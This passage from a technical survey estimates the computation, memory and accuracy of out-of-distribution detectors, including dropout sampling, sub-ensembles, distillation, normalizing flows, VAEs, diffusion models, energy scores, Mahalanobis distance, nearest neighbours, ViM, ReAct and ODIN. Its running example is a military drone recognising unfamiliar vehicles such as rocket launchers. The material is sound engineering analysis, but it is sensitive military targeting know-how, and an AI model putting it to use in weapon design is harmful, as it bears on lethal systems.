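| One network | 0.9 s | 0.79 | 3.5% |
| Ensemble of three | 2.7 s | 0.89 | 0.7% |
| Dropout, whole network run each time | 2.8 s | 0.86 | 1.3% |
| Dropout, early layers run once | 1.4 s | 0.86 | 1.3% |

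The Dice score measures overlap and has a maximum of 1, and calibration error is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. Storing the early result halved the time without changing the scores, because the calculation is the same. The times imply that the repeated layers took about 0.25 seconds of the original 0.9. At that rate, twenty passes would take nearly 6 seconds, so the saving depends on how little time the repeated layers take. All these times are far too long for a drone, but Rock and colleagues did not use the board's graphics processor.

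The drawback of this approach is that every pass uses the same early features. If the early layers extract much the same features from a launcher as from a truck, every pass is likely to give the same answer. Müller and colleagues compared dropout in early and late layers and found that late placement was not always worse. In RT-DETRx, another object detector, late placement improved both calibration and the ranking of correct detections above wrong ones. In YOLOv8x, it improved the ranking but made calibration slightly worse. These tests used familiar classes of object, so they are only indirect evidence about novel ones.

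### Sharing weights between ensemble members

In a sub-ensemble, the members also share their early layers, and each has its own separately trained copy of the last layers, known as a head. With the same split of 18 milliseconds for the early layers and 2 for the last, five heads would take 28 milliseconds, compared with 100 for a full ensemble of five. Early-exit ensembles, which take extra predictions from partway through a network, are a related design for microcontrollers.

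Klein's sub-ensemble gave LeNet-5 ten heads, which added less than 3% to its operations. The sub-ensemble processed the batch of 128 images in 7.94 milliseconds, compared with 8.17 for the single network and 81.69 for the full ensemble. On a tiny network with proportionally larger heads, ten heads tripled the number of operations, so the saving was smaller.

Heads that receive identical features can easily learn to make identical predictions. Klein's training method therefore penalises them for agreeing on a separate set of images that differ from the training data. In a test of telling digits from pictures of clothing, the sub-ensemble had an AUROC of 0.994, compared with 0.990 for an ensemble of five full networks. This is an easy, far-OOD test because clothing looks nothing like digits. The results also depend on which images engineers choose for the penalty. A drone's designers would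 have to choose stand-ins for vehicles they cannot anticipate, and the heads might still agree on the real ones.

Copying the last layers can take a lot of memory even when it adds little computing time. In ResNet-32, a small image classifier, Ahmed and colleagues found that the last two convolutional layers and the classifier hold about 75% of the weights. With five copies of those layers, the network would have about four times as many weights. Dropout in the last layers avoids this extra memory because every pass uses the same weights.

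Other designs share most weights throughout the network, which saves memory but does not reduce arithmetic. BatchEnsemble stores one full set of weights and, for each layer, gives each member two short lists of numbers that scale the layer's inputs and outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million shared weights, and each member adds 2,000 numbers. Five members therefore take about 1% more memory than one.

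Ahmed and colleagues' own design, Tiny Deep Ensemble, duplicates only the normalization layers, which rescale values between the main layers and hold about 1% of a network's parameters. Engineers can train the full network once, freeze its main weights and then train several versions of the normalization layers. Ahmed and colleagues say the design needs a single forward pass and has the same latency as one network. But that pass processes M copies of the input as a batch, so it requires about M times the arithmetic, and the latency stays the same only if the processor has enough idle capacity. If one frame already uses the whole processor, a five-member version of the 20-millisecond network would take about 100 milliseconds, as long as an ordinary ensemble.

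### Training one network to imitate an ensemble

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggested distillation for devices with little memory. Engineers train and run the full ensemble on ground computers, record its outputs on a set of images, and train a single student network to reproduce them. Only the student runs in flight, and it takes about the same 20 milliseconds as any network of its size.

The student has to learn the ensemble's disagreement as well as its average prediction. Ensembles A and B in the earlier example have the same average, so a student that learned only averages could not distinguish them. In *Efficient Estimation and Exploitation of Predictive Uncertainties in Deep Learning-based Machine Vision*, Landgraf (2025) trained students to reproduce an ensemble's uncertainty directly. One student labels every pixel of a scene and estimates its distance from the camera. Landgraf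 reports that this student's uncertainty estimates were as good as the ensemble's or better, with about a tenth of the computation.

Distillation weakens the reason to expect disagreement on novel objects. Ensemble members can disagree about a launcher because each processes the image and training never made their answers agree. The student has to predict that disagreement from what it learned on other images, so it may give a launcher low uncertainty, just as a classifier may give it high confidence. Well-trained members also agree on most of their training images, which leaves the student few examples of disagreement to learn from. Landgraf found that a student for pixel labelling remained reliable under domain shift (a change in the kind of images it receives), but this can be a milder test than a new type of vehicle.

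### Calculating the spread in one pass

Sampling estimates how much a prediction varies by running the network repeatedly. Analytic variance propagation calculates the variation instead. Each weight has a mean and a variance, and the software works out the mean and variance of every value in the network, layer by layer. If a weight w and an input x vary independently, their product has:

mean = mean(w) × mean(x)

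variance = var(w) × mean(x)² + mean(w)² × var(x) + var(w) × var(x)

For a weight with mean 2 and variance 0.1, and an input with mean 3 and variance 0.5, the product has a mean of 6 and a variance of 0.9 + 2 + 0.05 = 2.95. A unit adds up the means and variances of its products, which are assumed to be independent.

The ReLU function complicates this because it sets negative values to zero, so its output is no longer a bell curve. Klein's version of the method replaces that output with a bell curve of the same mean and variance, then continues to the next layer. For example, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 becomes one with mean 0.40 and variance 0.34.

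*The Benefit of the Doubt* (2021) applies a similar approximation to networks that already use dropout, without retraining them. In tests on two embedded GPU modules, the Jetson TX2 and Jetson Nano, its best result was a 28-fold cut in energy use compared with other methods of estimating uncertainty.

A single pass of this kind can be much slower than an ordinary one. In Klein's tests on the Cortex-A72, LeNet-5 took 0.75 milliseconds to process ten images normally and 10.0 milliseconds with variance propagation. The software has to store and process twice as many numbers, simple operations such as ReLU take much more computation, and each type of layer needs custom code. If the same thirteenfold slowdown applied to the 20-millisecond network, one pass would take about 266 milliseconds. A simpler network in Klein's tests slowed down only fourfold, and at that rate the pass would take about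 80 milliseconds.

Klein reports that variance propagation was 119 times faster than drawing 30 random samples, which took 1,196 milliseconds. Much of that difference comes from software, because the sampling version ran in Pyro, a Python library, while Klein compiled and tuned the other versions for the chip. Thirty passes of the tuned ordinary network would take about 23 milliseconds, not counting the time to draw random weights, so by that comparison variance propagation is a little over twice as fast.

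Variance propagation also loses some accuracy. In telling familiar images from novel ones, LeNet-5 had an AUROC of 0.966 with variance propagation and 0.986 with sampling, although the simpler network did better with variance propagation. Assuming that every value follows a bell curve mainly affects mutual information, the measure of disagreement. In an artificial example with strong disagreement, Klein found that this assumption lowered mutual information by about 44%, from 0.109 to 0.061, while total entropy stayed the same.

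## Calculated cost of generative density models

A generative density model learns what familiar images look like and gives each new image a density, p(x), which should be low for novel images. It is usually a separate network from the classifier, so a drone has to run both. On a small image, a normalizing flow (one kind of density model) needs about seven times the arithmetic of an ordinary classifier, and a diffusion model needs at least a hundred times. Density is also an unreliable measure of novelty, because several kinds of model give some plainly novel images higher densities than familiar ones.

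### From density to a novelty score

A classifier estimates the probability of each class given the image, and can ignore anything that doesn't help it tell the classes apart. A density model has to account for every pixel, including sky and grass, so it needs its own network. Fitting a density to the classifier's internal features is much cheaper, but it models those features and not the image. Engineers train the density model on the monitored network's training images, without labels. In flight, the novelty score is:

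S(x) = −log p(x)

Researchers often report density in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image. A 32-by-32-pixel colour image has 3,072 values. A lower figure means a higher density, and so a more familiar image.

Every pixel contributes to the score, so a small object has little effect on it. A vehicle of 40 by 20 pixels covers 0.2% of a 640 by 640 frame. *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2022) reduces this problem by giving more weight to the parts of the image that most influence the monitored network's output. Finding those parts takes extra computation.

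### Autoregressive models

An autoregressive model, such as PixelCNN, predicts each pixel from the ones before it and multiplies the results:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ given x₁) × ... × p(xₙ given all earlier pixels)

Novelty detection mostly avoids the slowness these models are known for. A camera frame already contains all its pixels, so the model can score it in one pass. Generating a 32 by 32 image, by contrast, takes 1,024 passes, because each pixel depends on the ones already generated. *PILC* (2022) describes the same bottleneck in decompressing images.

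That pass still requires a large network. PixelCNN++, an improved version of PixelCNN, has 53.7 million parameters according to *A Learned Pixel-by-Pixel Lossless Image Compression Method* (2022), about twice as many as ResNet-50. At 32 bits each, the parameters take up 215 MB, and a Raspberry Pi 5 would need about 13 milliseconds just to read them from memory.

### Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow is a reversible function that turns an image x into a set of values z that follow a standard bell curve. The change-of-variables formula then gives the density of the image:

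log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(∂z/∂x)|

The last term corrects for how much the function stretches or squeezes the space around x. Suppose familiar inputs are single numbers with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the flow doubles them. The bell curve's density at z = 0 is 0.40, so the density at x = 0 is 0.40 × 2 = 0.80.

For images, calculating the determinant directly would be far too slow. Most flows therefore use coupling layers, which split the values into two halves, u₁ and u₂. A small network reads u₁ and outputs a scale s and a shift t for each value in u₂:

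v₁ = u₁

v₂ = s × u₂ + t

The log determinant is then the sum of log s. Nearly all of a flow's computation is in its many small networks.

Glow is a widely used flow. *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (2024) used a version for 32 by 32 images with 32 coupling layers at each of three resolutions. *Normalizing flows for random fields in cosmology* (2021) describes each of Glow's small networks as having three convolutional layers, with filters 3, 1 and 3 pixels wide. With 512 channels, this layout works out at 4.0 billion MACs per image and about 44 million parameters, which matches the 44.2 million parameters that *NanoFlow* (2020) lists for Glow.

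Computing 4.0 billion MACs would take about 160 milliseconds at the speed that Capogrosso and colleagues measured on the STM32N6 microcontroller. Glow's weights would not fit in the chip's 4.2 MB of memory, because they would take up 44 MB even at 8 bits each.

In *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (2020), Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues designed a flow to match ResNet-50 as closely as possible on images of 224 by 224 pixels. The flow needed about twice as many parameters and operations as ResNet-50. One reason is that a flow cannot discard information, so it keeps all 150,528 of an image's values, whereas ResNet-50 reduces them to 2,048 features.

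This flow can also classify images, so it could replace the monitored network. Because it needs twice the computation of a 20-millisecond classifier, it would take 40 milliseconds alone, or 60 milliseconds in total if both ran. Both times exceed the 33 milliseconds between frames. The flow's classification accuracy ranged from 67.3% to 76.3%, compared with 77.4% for ResNet-50, and its most accurate versions were the worst at modelling density.

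### Variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder (VAE) has two parts. The encoder compresses an image into a short latent code z, giving a mean and a variance for each value in it, and the decoder reconstructs the image from that code. A VAE cannot calculate p(x) exactly, so it uses a lower limit, the evidence lower bound:

log p(x) ≥ average of log p(x given z) − KL(q(z given x) ‖ p(z))

The first term measures how well the decoder reconstructs the image. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the image's code and a standard bell curve, and it grows as the code becomes more unusual.

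A detector that scores how well each frame is reconstructed has to run both an encoder and a decoder. Cai and Koutsoukos generate several reconstructions per frame to make the result more reliable. Ten reconstructions take one encoder pass and ten decoder passes, so if each pass needs the same compute, the total is 11 passes, compared with two for a single reconstruction. They report that their detector's running time was comparable to that of the networks it monitored, so adding it would roughly double the time per frame.

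A detector that scores only the latent code doesn't need the decoder in flight. For each value in the code, with mean μ and variance σ², the divergence is:

½ × (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

A latent variable with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.8 adds 0.17 to the KL divergence from a standard normal distribution, while one with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 adds 2.3. Summing these terms takes almost no time. In *Compressing VAE-Based Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Embedded Deployment*, Bansal, Yuhas and Easwaran (2024) discard the decoder's weights after training and then shrink the network further. The decoder usually mirrors the encoder, so dropping it removes about half the computation.

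Latent scoring could miss a rocket launcher if the encoder gave it much the same code as a truck. Without the decoder, there is no reconstruction to compare with the image and reveal the launch tubes. *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications* (Feng, Ng and Easwaran, 2021) points out that engineers cannot control which latent values respond to which kind of novelty. Bansal and colleagues also found that a lower training loss did not necessarily make a VAE a better detector, so engineers cannot rely on the loss to choose between designs.

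More elaborate VAEs use several layers of latent codes. *Split Hierarchical Variational Compression* (2022) reports that three of these VAEs took 0.5 to 1.0 milliseconds per 32 by 32 image, while a flow model took 2.1 milliseconds. These times are averages over batches of 100 images, so they don't measure the latency of processing a single image.

### Diffusion models

Engineers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to familiar images and teaching a network to remove it. The simplest novelty score is the reconstruction error, the difference between the original image and the cleaned-up one. Detectors usually add and remove noise at several noise levels, and each repetition takes one or more passes through a large network.

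*OBS-Diff* (2025) lists 35.7 million parameters and 6.1 billion MACs per pass for a standard diffusion network on 32 by 32 images. In *DUO*, Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) counted the passes that several detectors need and timed them on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre graphics processor. The table combines these figures with the calculation for Glow. The classifier is ResNet-18, whose usual layout for images of this size works out at 0.56 billion MACs.

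| Network or detector | Passes | Total MACs (billions) | Relative to classifier | Time on A100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 classifier | 1 | 0.56 | 1× | – |
| Glow (flow) | 1 | 4.0 | 7× | – |
| DiffPath (diffusion) | 10 | 61 | 110× | 0.29 s |
| GEPC (diffusion) | 16 | 98 | 170× | 0.15 s |
| DUO (diffusion) | 197 | 1,200 | 2,100× | 0.28 s |
| DDPM-OOD (diffusion) | 350 | 2,100 | 3,800× | 3.6 s |
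| LMD (diffusion) | 10,000 | 61,000 | 110,000× | 191 s |

The totals assume that every diffusion detector uses the same network, which is only roughly true. DUO takes about as long as DiffPath, although it makes twenty times as many passes, because most of its passes can run at the same time. A drone's processor has much less spare capacity than an A100 to run passes in parallel. Even the fastest time, 0.15 seconds, spans more than four frames at 30 frames a second.

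Pruning reduces the computation, but not by enough. *OBS-Diff* reports that pruning lowered it to 2.1 billion MACs per pass, with some loss of quality in the generated images. Ten passes would still need nearly 40 times as much arithmetic as the classifier, and the tests did not cover novelty detection.

The computation grows in proportion to the number of pixels. A 640 by 640 frame has 400 times as many pixels as a 32 by 32 image, so the same Glow layout would need about 1,600 billion MACs. Shrinking the frame to 32 by 32 would avoid this, but a vehicle 40 pixels wide would then be only two pixels wide. Checking only the patches that an object detector picks out would keep more detail, but would leave out any vehicles the detector missed.

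The accuracy results below were measured on small civilian images, so they are better evidence of how density models fail than of how often they would fail on a drone.

### Novel images with higher densities

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a small version of Glow on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles. The model averaged 2.39 bits per dimension on SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers, and 3.46 on CIFAR-10 photographs it had not seen. Over the 3,072 values in an image, the house numbers' log-likelihood was therefore about 3,300 bits higher on average.

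PixelCNN and a VAE failed in the same way, as did flows trained on celebrity faces or on ImageNet. Averaging five flows gave nearly identical results but took five times as much compute.

In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim and Yoon (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 test with a different flow and got an AUROC of 0.03. Reversing the score would raise that to 0.97. But a flow trained on house numbers already had an AUROC of 0.997 on CIFAR-10 photographs, and reversing its score would lower that to 0.003. Engineers would therefore need to know in advance whether to reverse the score.

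### Why the density fails

The probability of a region is its density multiplied by its volume, and in a space with thousands of dimensions almost all the volume is far from the centre. A standard bell curve in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the centre, about e^1536 times that of a typical sample, but nearly all samples lie about √3,072 ≈ 55 units away, in a thin shell called the typical set. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review, gives this difference between density and probability as one reason why novel data can have a higher density than familiar data.

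Images with little variation are closer to the centre. Suppose a model expects each value to have a standard deviation of 1, and novel images have the same average but a standard deviation of 0.8. Their log density is higher by an average of ½ × (1 − 0.64) = 0.18 per value, or about 550 over the whole image. Nalisnick and colleagues found that house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less. Images of a single colour had the highest density, at 0.59 bits per dimension.

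Reducing the contrast also raised the density of both sets of images. Fog reduces contrast too, so a density model might rate a foggy frame as more familiar than a clear one. A uniform grey image from a faulty camera could be rated the most familiar of all.

*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) explains the failure in terms of entropy, which here measures how varied and complex a set of images is. Kim and Yoon give the formula, where P is the familiar data, Q the novel data and M the model:

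average log density of P − average log density of Q = KL(Q ‖ M) − KL(P ‖ M) + H(Q) − H(P)

A detector is reliable only if the left side is positive. A perfect model of the familiar data makes KL(P ‖ M) zero, but the left side can still be negative if the novel images have much lower entropy. A larger or better-trained model may therefore still give an unreliable detector.

### Corrections and their cost

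A likelihood ratio compares the main model with a second one that captures only general background statistics:

S(x) = log p_background(x) − log p(x)

The background model is meant to cancel out whatever makes an image simple but not familiar. If it is the same size as the main model, running both doubles the computation, to about 8 billion MACs for Glow.

A complexity correction replaces the background model with an ordinary image compressor such as PNG, and subtracts the compressed size L(x), in bits:

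S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

The corrected score is the density model's bits per dimension minus PNG's. PNG needs 5.71 bits for CIFAR-10, so a photograph that needs 3.46 under the model scores 3.46 − 5.71 = −2.25. If PNG needed only 4 bits for a simpler image of a house number, that image would score 2.39 − 4 = −1.61 and correctly rank as more novel. The correction adds one compression per frame. Feng and colleagues used a similar correction on driving scenes, and it raised the F1 score for fog and darkness by up to 8%.

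A typicality test flags images whose density is unusually low or unusually high. Mackowiak and colleagues do this with two thresholds, which add almost no computation. The test cannot detect a novel image whose density falls in the normal range.

Another correction, WAIC, lowers an image's familiarity score when several density models disagree about it. Feng and colleagues describe a version that needs five models or 16 samples, and warn that such methods may be too slow for embedded computers. Results for WAIC also vary widely. For distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers, Javid and colleagues list an AUROC of 0.76, while *GEPC* (Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues, 2026) lists 0.14.

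Kim and Yoon compared three of the corrections on the same kind of flow. The table gives the AUROC for four pairs of familiar and novel images.

| Score | CIFAR-10, then house numbers | CIFAR-10, then faces | House numbers, then CIFAR-10 | Digits, then clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density alone | 0.03 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| Complexity correction | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.34 |
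| Typicality test | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Feature similarity, no density model | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each correction greatly improves the first result but does badly on at least one other pair. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) argues that such corrections use only one or a few numbers from the model and ignore most of the information inside it. The paper's method compares whole batches of inputs, so it would not suit a drone that has to judge each frame as it arrives.

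The last row of the table is the strongest argument against using this much compute. The method in that row uses ResNet-152, a classifier trained on ImageNet, to compare each image's features with those of the familiar images. On a 32 by 32 image, ResNet-152 needs about 0.23 billion MACs, compared with 4.0 billion for Glow, although searching the stored features takes additional compute.

### Whether newer detectors avoid the problem

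Kim and Yoon's method adds random noise to each image before the flow scores it, with more noise for images whose ResNet-152 features look unfamiliar. This raised the AUROC on house numbers from 0.03 to 0.99, but feature similarity alone did slightly better. The method worked about as well when the flow received only the noise, which suggests that the flow contributed little in these tests.

Diffusion models can fail in the same way as flows. Rouzoumka and colleagues list an AUROC of 0.09 for a diffusion model's likelihood on CIFAR-10 against house numbers. Reconstruction error can also be lower for novel images than for familiar ones, as Javid and colleagues prove with a simple example. Suppose familiar images lie at −1 and +1, and a novel image lies at 0. Heavy noise hides which side an image came from, so the network predicts the average, 0. The squared error is then 1 for the familiar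 images and 0 for the novel one. A diffusion model might likewise reconstruct a vehicle that looks halfway between a truck and a tank better than it reconstructs either.

DUO adds a second signal to reconstruction error. It nudges the noisy image in 32 random directions and measures how strongly the network's internal features respond. This takes 192 of its 197 passes. Its average AUROC over 12 pairs of image collections was 0.897, compared with 0.838 for the best earlier method. On CIFAR-10 against house numbers it scored 0.986, so it largely avoids the original failure. But when the familiar set was CIFAR-100, a similar collection with more classes, it scored only 0.657 on CIFAR-10, a near-OOD test, and 0.544 on faces. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still describes generative models as worse at novelty detection than dedicated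 discriminative ones.

GEPC checks whether a diffusion network gives consistent answers when software flips, rotates or slightly shifts an image. Rouzoumka and colleagues, some of them at the French aerospace research centre ONERA, tested it on radar images of the sea. They used a network trained on ordinary photographs and did not retrain it on radar data. The inconsistencies were concentrated on ships and their wakes. This test is closer to military sensing than most tests of density models, but finding a ship against open water is much easier than recognising that a vehicle is of an unfamiliar type.

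## Detectors that need only one forward pass

A single-pass detector calculates its novelty score from values that the monitored network has already computed for a frame. Most of these detectors add less than 1% to a classifier's arithmetic, and their stored data ranges from nothing to about 100 MB. If the network computes the same internal values for a picture of a novel vehicle as for a picture of a familiar one, no single-pass detector can tell them apart.

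A ResNet-18 with ten classes, for example, needs 0.56 billion MACs to process a 32 by 32 image. Its second-to-last layer produces 512 numbers, called features, and its last layer combines them into ten logits, which takes 5,120 MACs.

### Scores from the outputs

The simplest score needs only the highest softmax confidence:

S(x) = 1 − max p_k(x)

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) gave random noise to a handwritten-digit classifier, and its confidence in its answers averaged 91%. Confidence still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because the classifier was usually even more confident about real digits. Confidence scores can therefore be badly wrong as probabilities and still be useful for ranking inputs.

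The maximum logit and the energy score use the logits directly, without softmax:

maximum logit: S(x) = −max f_k(x)

energy: S(x) = −log(sum over all classes of exp(f_k(x)))

The minus signs make a higher score mean a more novel input. Suppose a truck has strong truck features and a rocket launcher has weaker ones, so that the network outputs these logits:

| | Truck | Launcher |
|---|---|---|
| Logits for truck, tank and car | 8, 1, 0 | 4, −3, −4 |
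| Softmax confidence in "truck" | 99.88% | 99.88% |
| Maximum logit | 8 | 4 |
| Log-sum-exp (minus the energy score) | 8.0 | 4.0 |

Softmax gives both pictures the same confidence, while the other two scores tell them apart. The logarithm of the confidence shows why:

log(highest confidence) = maximum logit − log-sum-exp

This is about −0.001 for both pictures. The maximum logit and the log-sum-exp are both 4 lower for the launcher, so the difference cancels out.

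*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives a real example from a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The classifier's confidence was 1.0 on a familiar photograph and 0.99 on a house number, but the log-sum-exp was 11.19 for the first and 7.11 for the second. Averaged over six collections of novel images, the energy score lowered the FPR95 from 51% to 33%. The AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and it fell on house numbers and surface textures.

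Softmax confidence can also be low for a familiar object when two classes look alike. If a classifier has separate classes for two similar trucks, a familiar truck might produce logits of 8, 8 and 0. Softmax then gives each truck class 50%, which looks like uncertainty, but the maximum logit is still 8. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) found that using the maximum logit instead of softmax confidence raised the average AUROC from 0.76 to 0.86 on a classifier of 365 kinds of scene. It made almost no difference on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are easy to tell apart.

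Most of that improvement came from far-OOD images such as textures and artificial blobs. In a near-OOD test on photographs of 69 other kinds of scene, the AUROC rose only from 0.61 to 0.64, and the FPR95 was 89%. With the maximum logit, a battlefield classifier that distinguishes many similar vehicles might therefore raise fewer false flags but still miss most unfamiliar vehicles.

These scores need no stored data except a threshold. The energy score adds ten exponentials, nine additions and a logarithm, which is negligible next to 0.56 billion MACs. All three scores miss a launcher that produces logits as large as a truck's. If the largest logit keeps rising as an input moves away from the training data, as can happen with the growing inputs that Hein and colleagues studied, the energy score makes that input look more and more familiar.

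### Mahalanobis distance

The features contain information that the logits lack. With 512 features and ten classes, the features can change in at least 502 independent directions without changing any logit. A launcher could differ from every training picture along those directions and still produce the logits of an ordinary truck.

Mahalanobis distance measures how far the features h are from the average features μ_c of the nearest class. It allows for how much familiar features normally vary:

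S(x) = min over classes of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary and how they vary together. Suppose there are only two features, which are independent and have variances of 4 and 0.25. A picture that differs from the class average by 2 in only the first feature has a squared distance of 2²/4 = 1. A difference of 2 in only the second feature gives 2²/0.25 = 16, because familiar pictures rarely differ from the average by that much in that feature.

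*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) uses one covariance matrix for all classes. With 512 features, the matrix has 262,144 entries and takes up 1.05 MB at four bytes each, and the ten class averages add 20 KB. Software can transform the features once and then compare them with each class average, which takes about 270,000 MACs, or 0.05% of the classifier's arithmetic.

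The matrix grows with the square of the number of features. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features and needs a 17 MB matrix, while a tiny network with 64 features needs 16 KB. The smaller matrix could fit on a microcontroller, though designs such as SNAP-UQ, QUTE and TCUQ are made specifically for these chips.

The method assumes that each class's features form a single bell-shaped cloud, with the same spread for every class. If some training pictures show trucks from above and others from the side, the truck class may form two clouds. The class average would then lie in the empty space between them, and the method could rate a launcher whose features fell there as very familiar.

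### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour detector makes no assumption about the shape of the clouds. It stores the features of the training images and measures the distance from a new image to its k-th closest stored neighbour:

S(x) = ‖z − z_(k)‖, where z = h / ‖h‖

For CIFAR-10, *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) used the distance from a new image to its 50th nearest neighbour. A short distance indicates a familiar input because it means that the image has many close neighbours. Dividing each feature vector by its length lowered the FPR95 on ImageNet by 61 percentage points. Without this step, the distances between familiar images can be large, because their feature vectors tend to be longer than those of novel images.

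CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Storing 512 floating-point numbers for each takes 50,000 × 512 × 4 bytes, or about 102 MB, roughly a hundred times the size of the covariance matrix. Comparing a new image with all 50,000 takes 26 million MACs, or about 5% of the classifier's arithmetic. The processor must also read all 102 MB from memory, which takes as long as reading ResNet-50's weights.

Engineers may not need to store every vector. In tests on ImageNet, Sun and colleagues kept a random 1% of the vectors and found an FPR95 of 39.2%, compared with 38.5% for the full set. This cuts storage from about 10.5 GB to 105 MB. If 1% were also enough for CIFAR-10, the 500 vectors would take up about 1 MB.

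The nearest-neighbour score's performance depends on training as well as storage. With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, its average FPR95 was 29%. Contrastive training, which teaches the network to produce similar features for pictures of the same class and different features for pictures of different classes, lowered this to 11%. A designer who cannot retrain the drone's network would have to accept the 29% figure.

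The detector is likely to flag a familiar vehicle as novel if the training set has few pictures of it and it doesn't resemble other vehicles. If there are only 30 training pictures of a certain truck, for example, a new picture of it cannot have 50 close neighbours from its own class. A smaller k would help, but would make the score depend more on a few unusual training pictures.

### Virtual-logit matching

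Virtual-logit matching (ViM) combines features and logits. Engineers first find the directions in which the features of familiar images vary most. These directions form the principal subspace, and the residual r(x) is the part of a new image's features that lies outside it. If features had three dimensions and those of familiar images lay close to a tabletop, the length of the residual would be the height of the new image's features above or below the table.

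ViM multiplies the length of the residual by a constant α and treats the result as the logit of an extra class, "novel". The softmax percentage of that class is the novelty score. In *ViM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) show that the following formula ranks images in the same order:

S(x) = α × ‖r(x)‖ − log(sum over all classes of exp(f_k(x)))

Engineers set α to the average maximum logit of familiar images divided by the average length of their residuals. If these averages are 8 and 2, α is 4. A truck with logits of 8, 1 and 0 and a residual of length 2 scores 4 × 2 − 8 = 0. A launcher with the same logits but a residual of length 5 scores 4 × 5 − 8 = 12, although the two would be equally familiar by energy score alone.

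With 256 directions in the principal subspace, ViM needs a 512-by-256 matrix, which takes up 0.5 MB and adds about 130,000 MACs. Wang and colleagues describe the added computation as comparable to that of the classifier's last layer, which is fair for a network with 1,000 classes. With ten classes, it is about 26 times that of the last layer, but still only 0.02% of the whole network's computation.

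The residual does not depend on which class an image resembles, and Wang and colleagues suggest that this is why residual-only scores do worse on a collection of photographs that differ subtly from familiar classes. ViM improves on these scores by adding the logits, and its average AUROC over four novel collections was 0.909, compared with 0.866 for the best earlier method. It still misses a launcher whose features stay within the principal subspace and whose truck logit is high. This could easily happen when the novel object is a new combination of familiar parts.

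### Clipping the features

Novel images sometimes produce a few unusually large features, which can push one logit up and create false confidence. ReAct limits every feature to a maximum c before the last layer:

h′ = min(h, c)

Suppose the truck logit is the sum of eight features. A truck whose features are all 0.8 has a logit of 6.4, and so does a launcher with one feature of 5.0 and seven of 0.2. Clipping each feature at 1.0 leaves the truck's logit unchanged but reduces the launcher's to 2.4, so the energy score can separate them.

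In *ReAct*, Sun, Guo and Li (2021) set the clipping threshold c so that 90% of familiar features were below it. Clipping reduced the average FPR95 from 58% to 31% with ResNet-50 and from 62% to 45% with the smaller MobileNet-v2. When c was low enough to clip 35% of familiar features, the FPR95 with ResNet-50 rose to 75%, worse than with no clipping.

ReAct stores one number and adds 512 comparisons. Clipping lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on familiar images from 75.1% to 73.8%, but the software can avoid this loss by running the last layer twice, once with clipping for the novelty score and once without it for the label. The second run adds 5,120 MACs in the ResNet-18 example. ReAct does not help detect a launcher that produces ordinary feature values, because there is nothing to clip.

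*Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors for Open-Set RF Fingerprinting* (2026) applies feature-reshaping methods to identifying radio transmitters from their signals. It describes two more of these methods: ASH, which sets small values to zero and sometimes rescales the rest, and VRA, which derives the reshaping function mathematically. Recognising an unfamiliar transmitter has military uses, and the calculation is the same as for photographs.

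### Why ODIN and the original Mahalanobis method are slow

ODIN, a detector from 2018, also uses softmax confidence, but it changes the image before calculating the final score. The software runs the network once, then works backwards through its layers to find how each pixel affects the confidence. It shifts every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the confidence, and runs the network again:

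x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of the confidence with respect to x)

The shift is meant to raise the confidence more for familiar images than for novel ones. Luan and colleagues count two forward passes and one backward pass for both ODIN and the original Mahalanobis method, and estimate that a backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward one. If a forward pass takes 20 milliseconds, the total is 20 + 40 + 20 = 80 milliseconds, during which a drone flying at 30 metres a second covers 2.4 metres.

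Lee and colleagues' full method can be even slower, because it measures the distance at several layers and calculates a separate shift for each. With five evenly spaced layers, the total is about ten forward passes, or 200 milliseconds, even though the backward and second forward passes for each layer only have to cover the network up to that layer.

Many inference chips cannot run a backward pass, because their software compiles the network into a fixed sequence of forward operations. Engineers could try to write the backward pass as a second sequence, but the chip would also have to keep intermediate results that it normally overwrites. This would be especially hard on a microcontroller, whose working memory is often nearly full after one forward pass.

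Without the input shift, the Mahalanobis method takes little computation but can be much less reliable. Lee and colleagues tested four versions on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, using images of house numbers as the novel inputs.

| Version | Novel images wrongly accepted (FPR95) |
|---|---|
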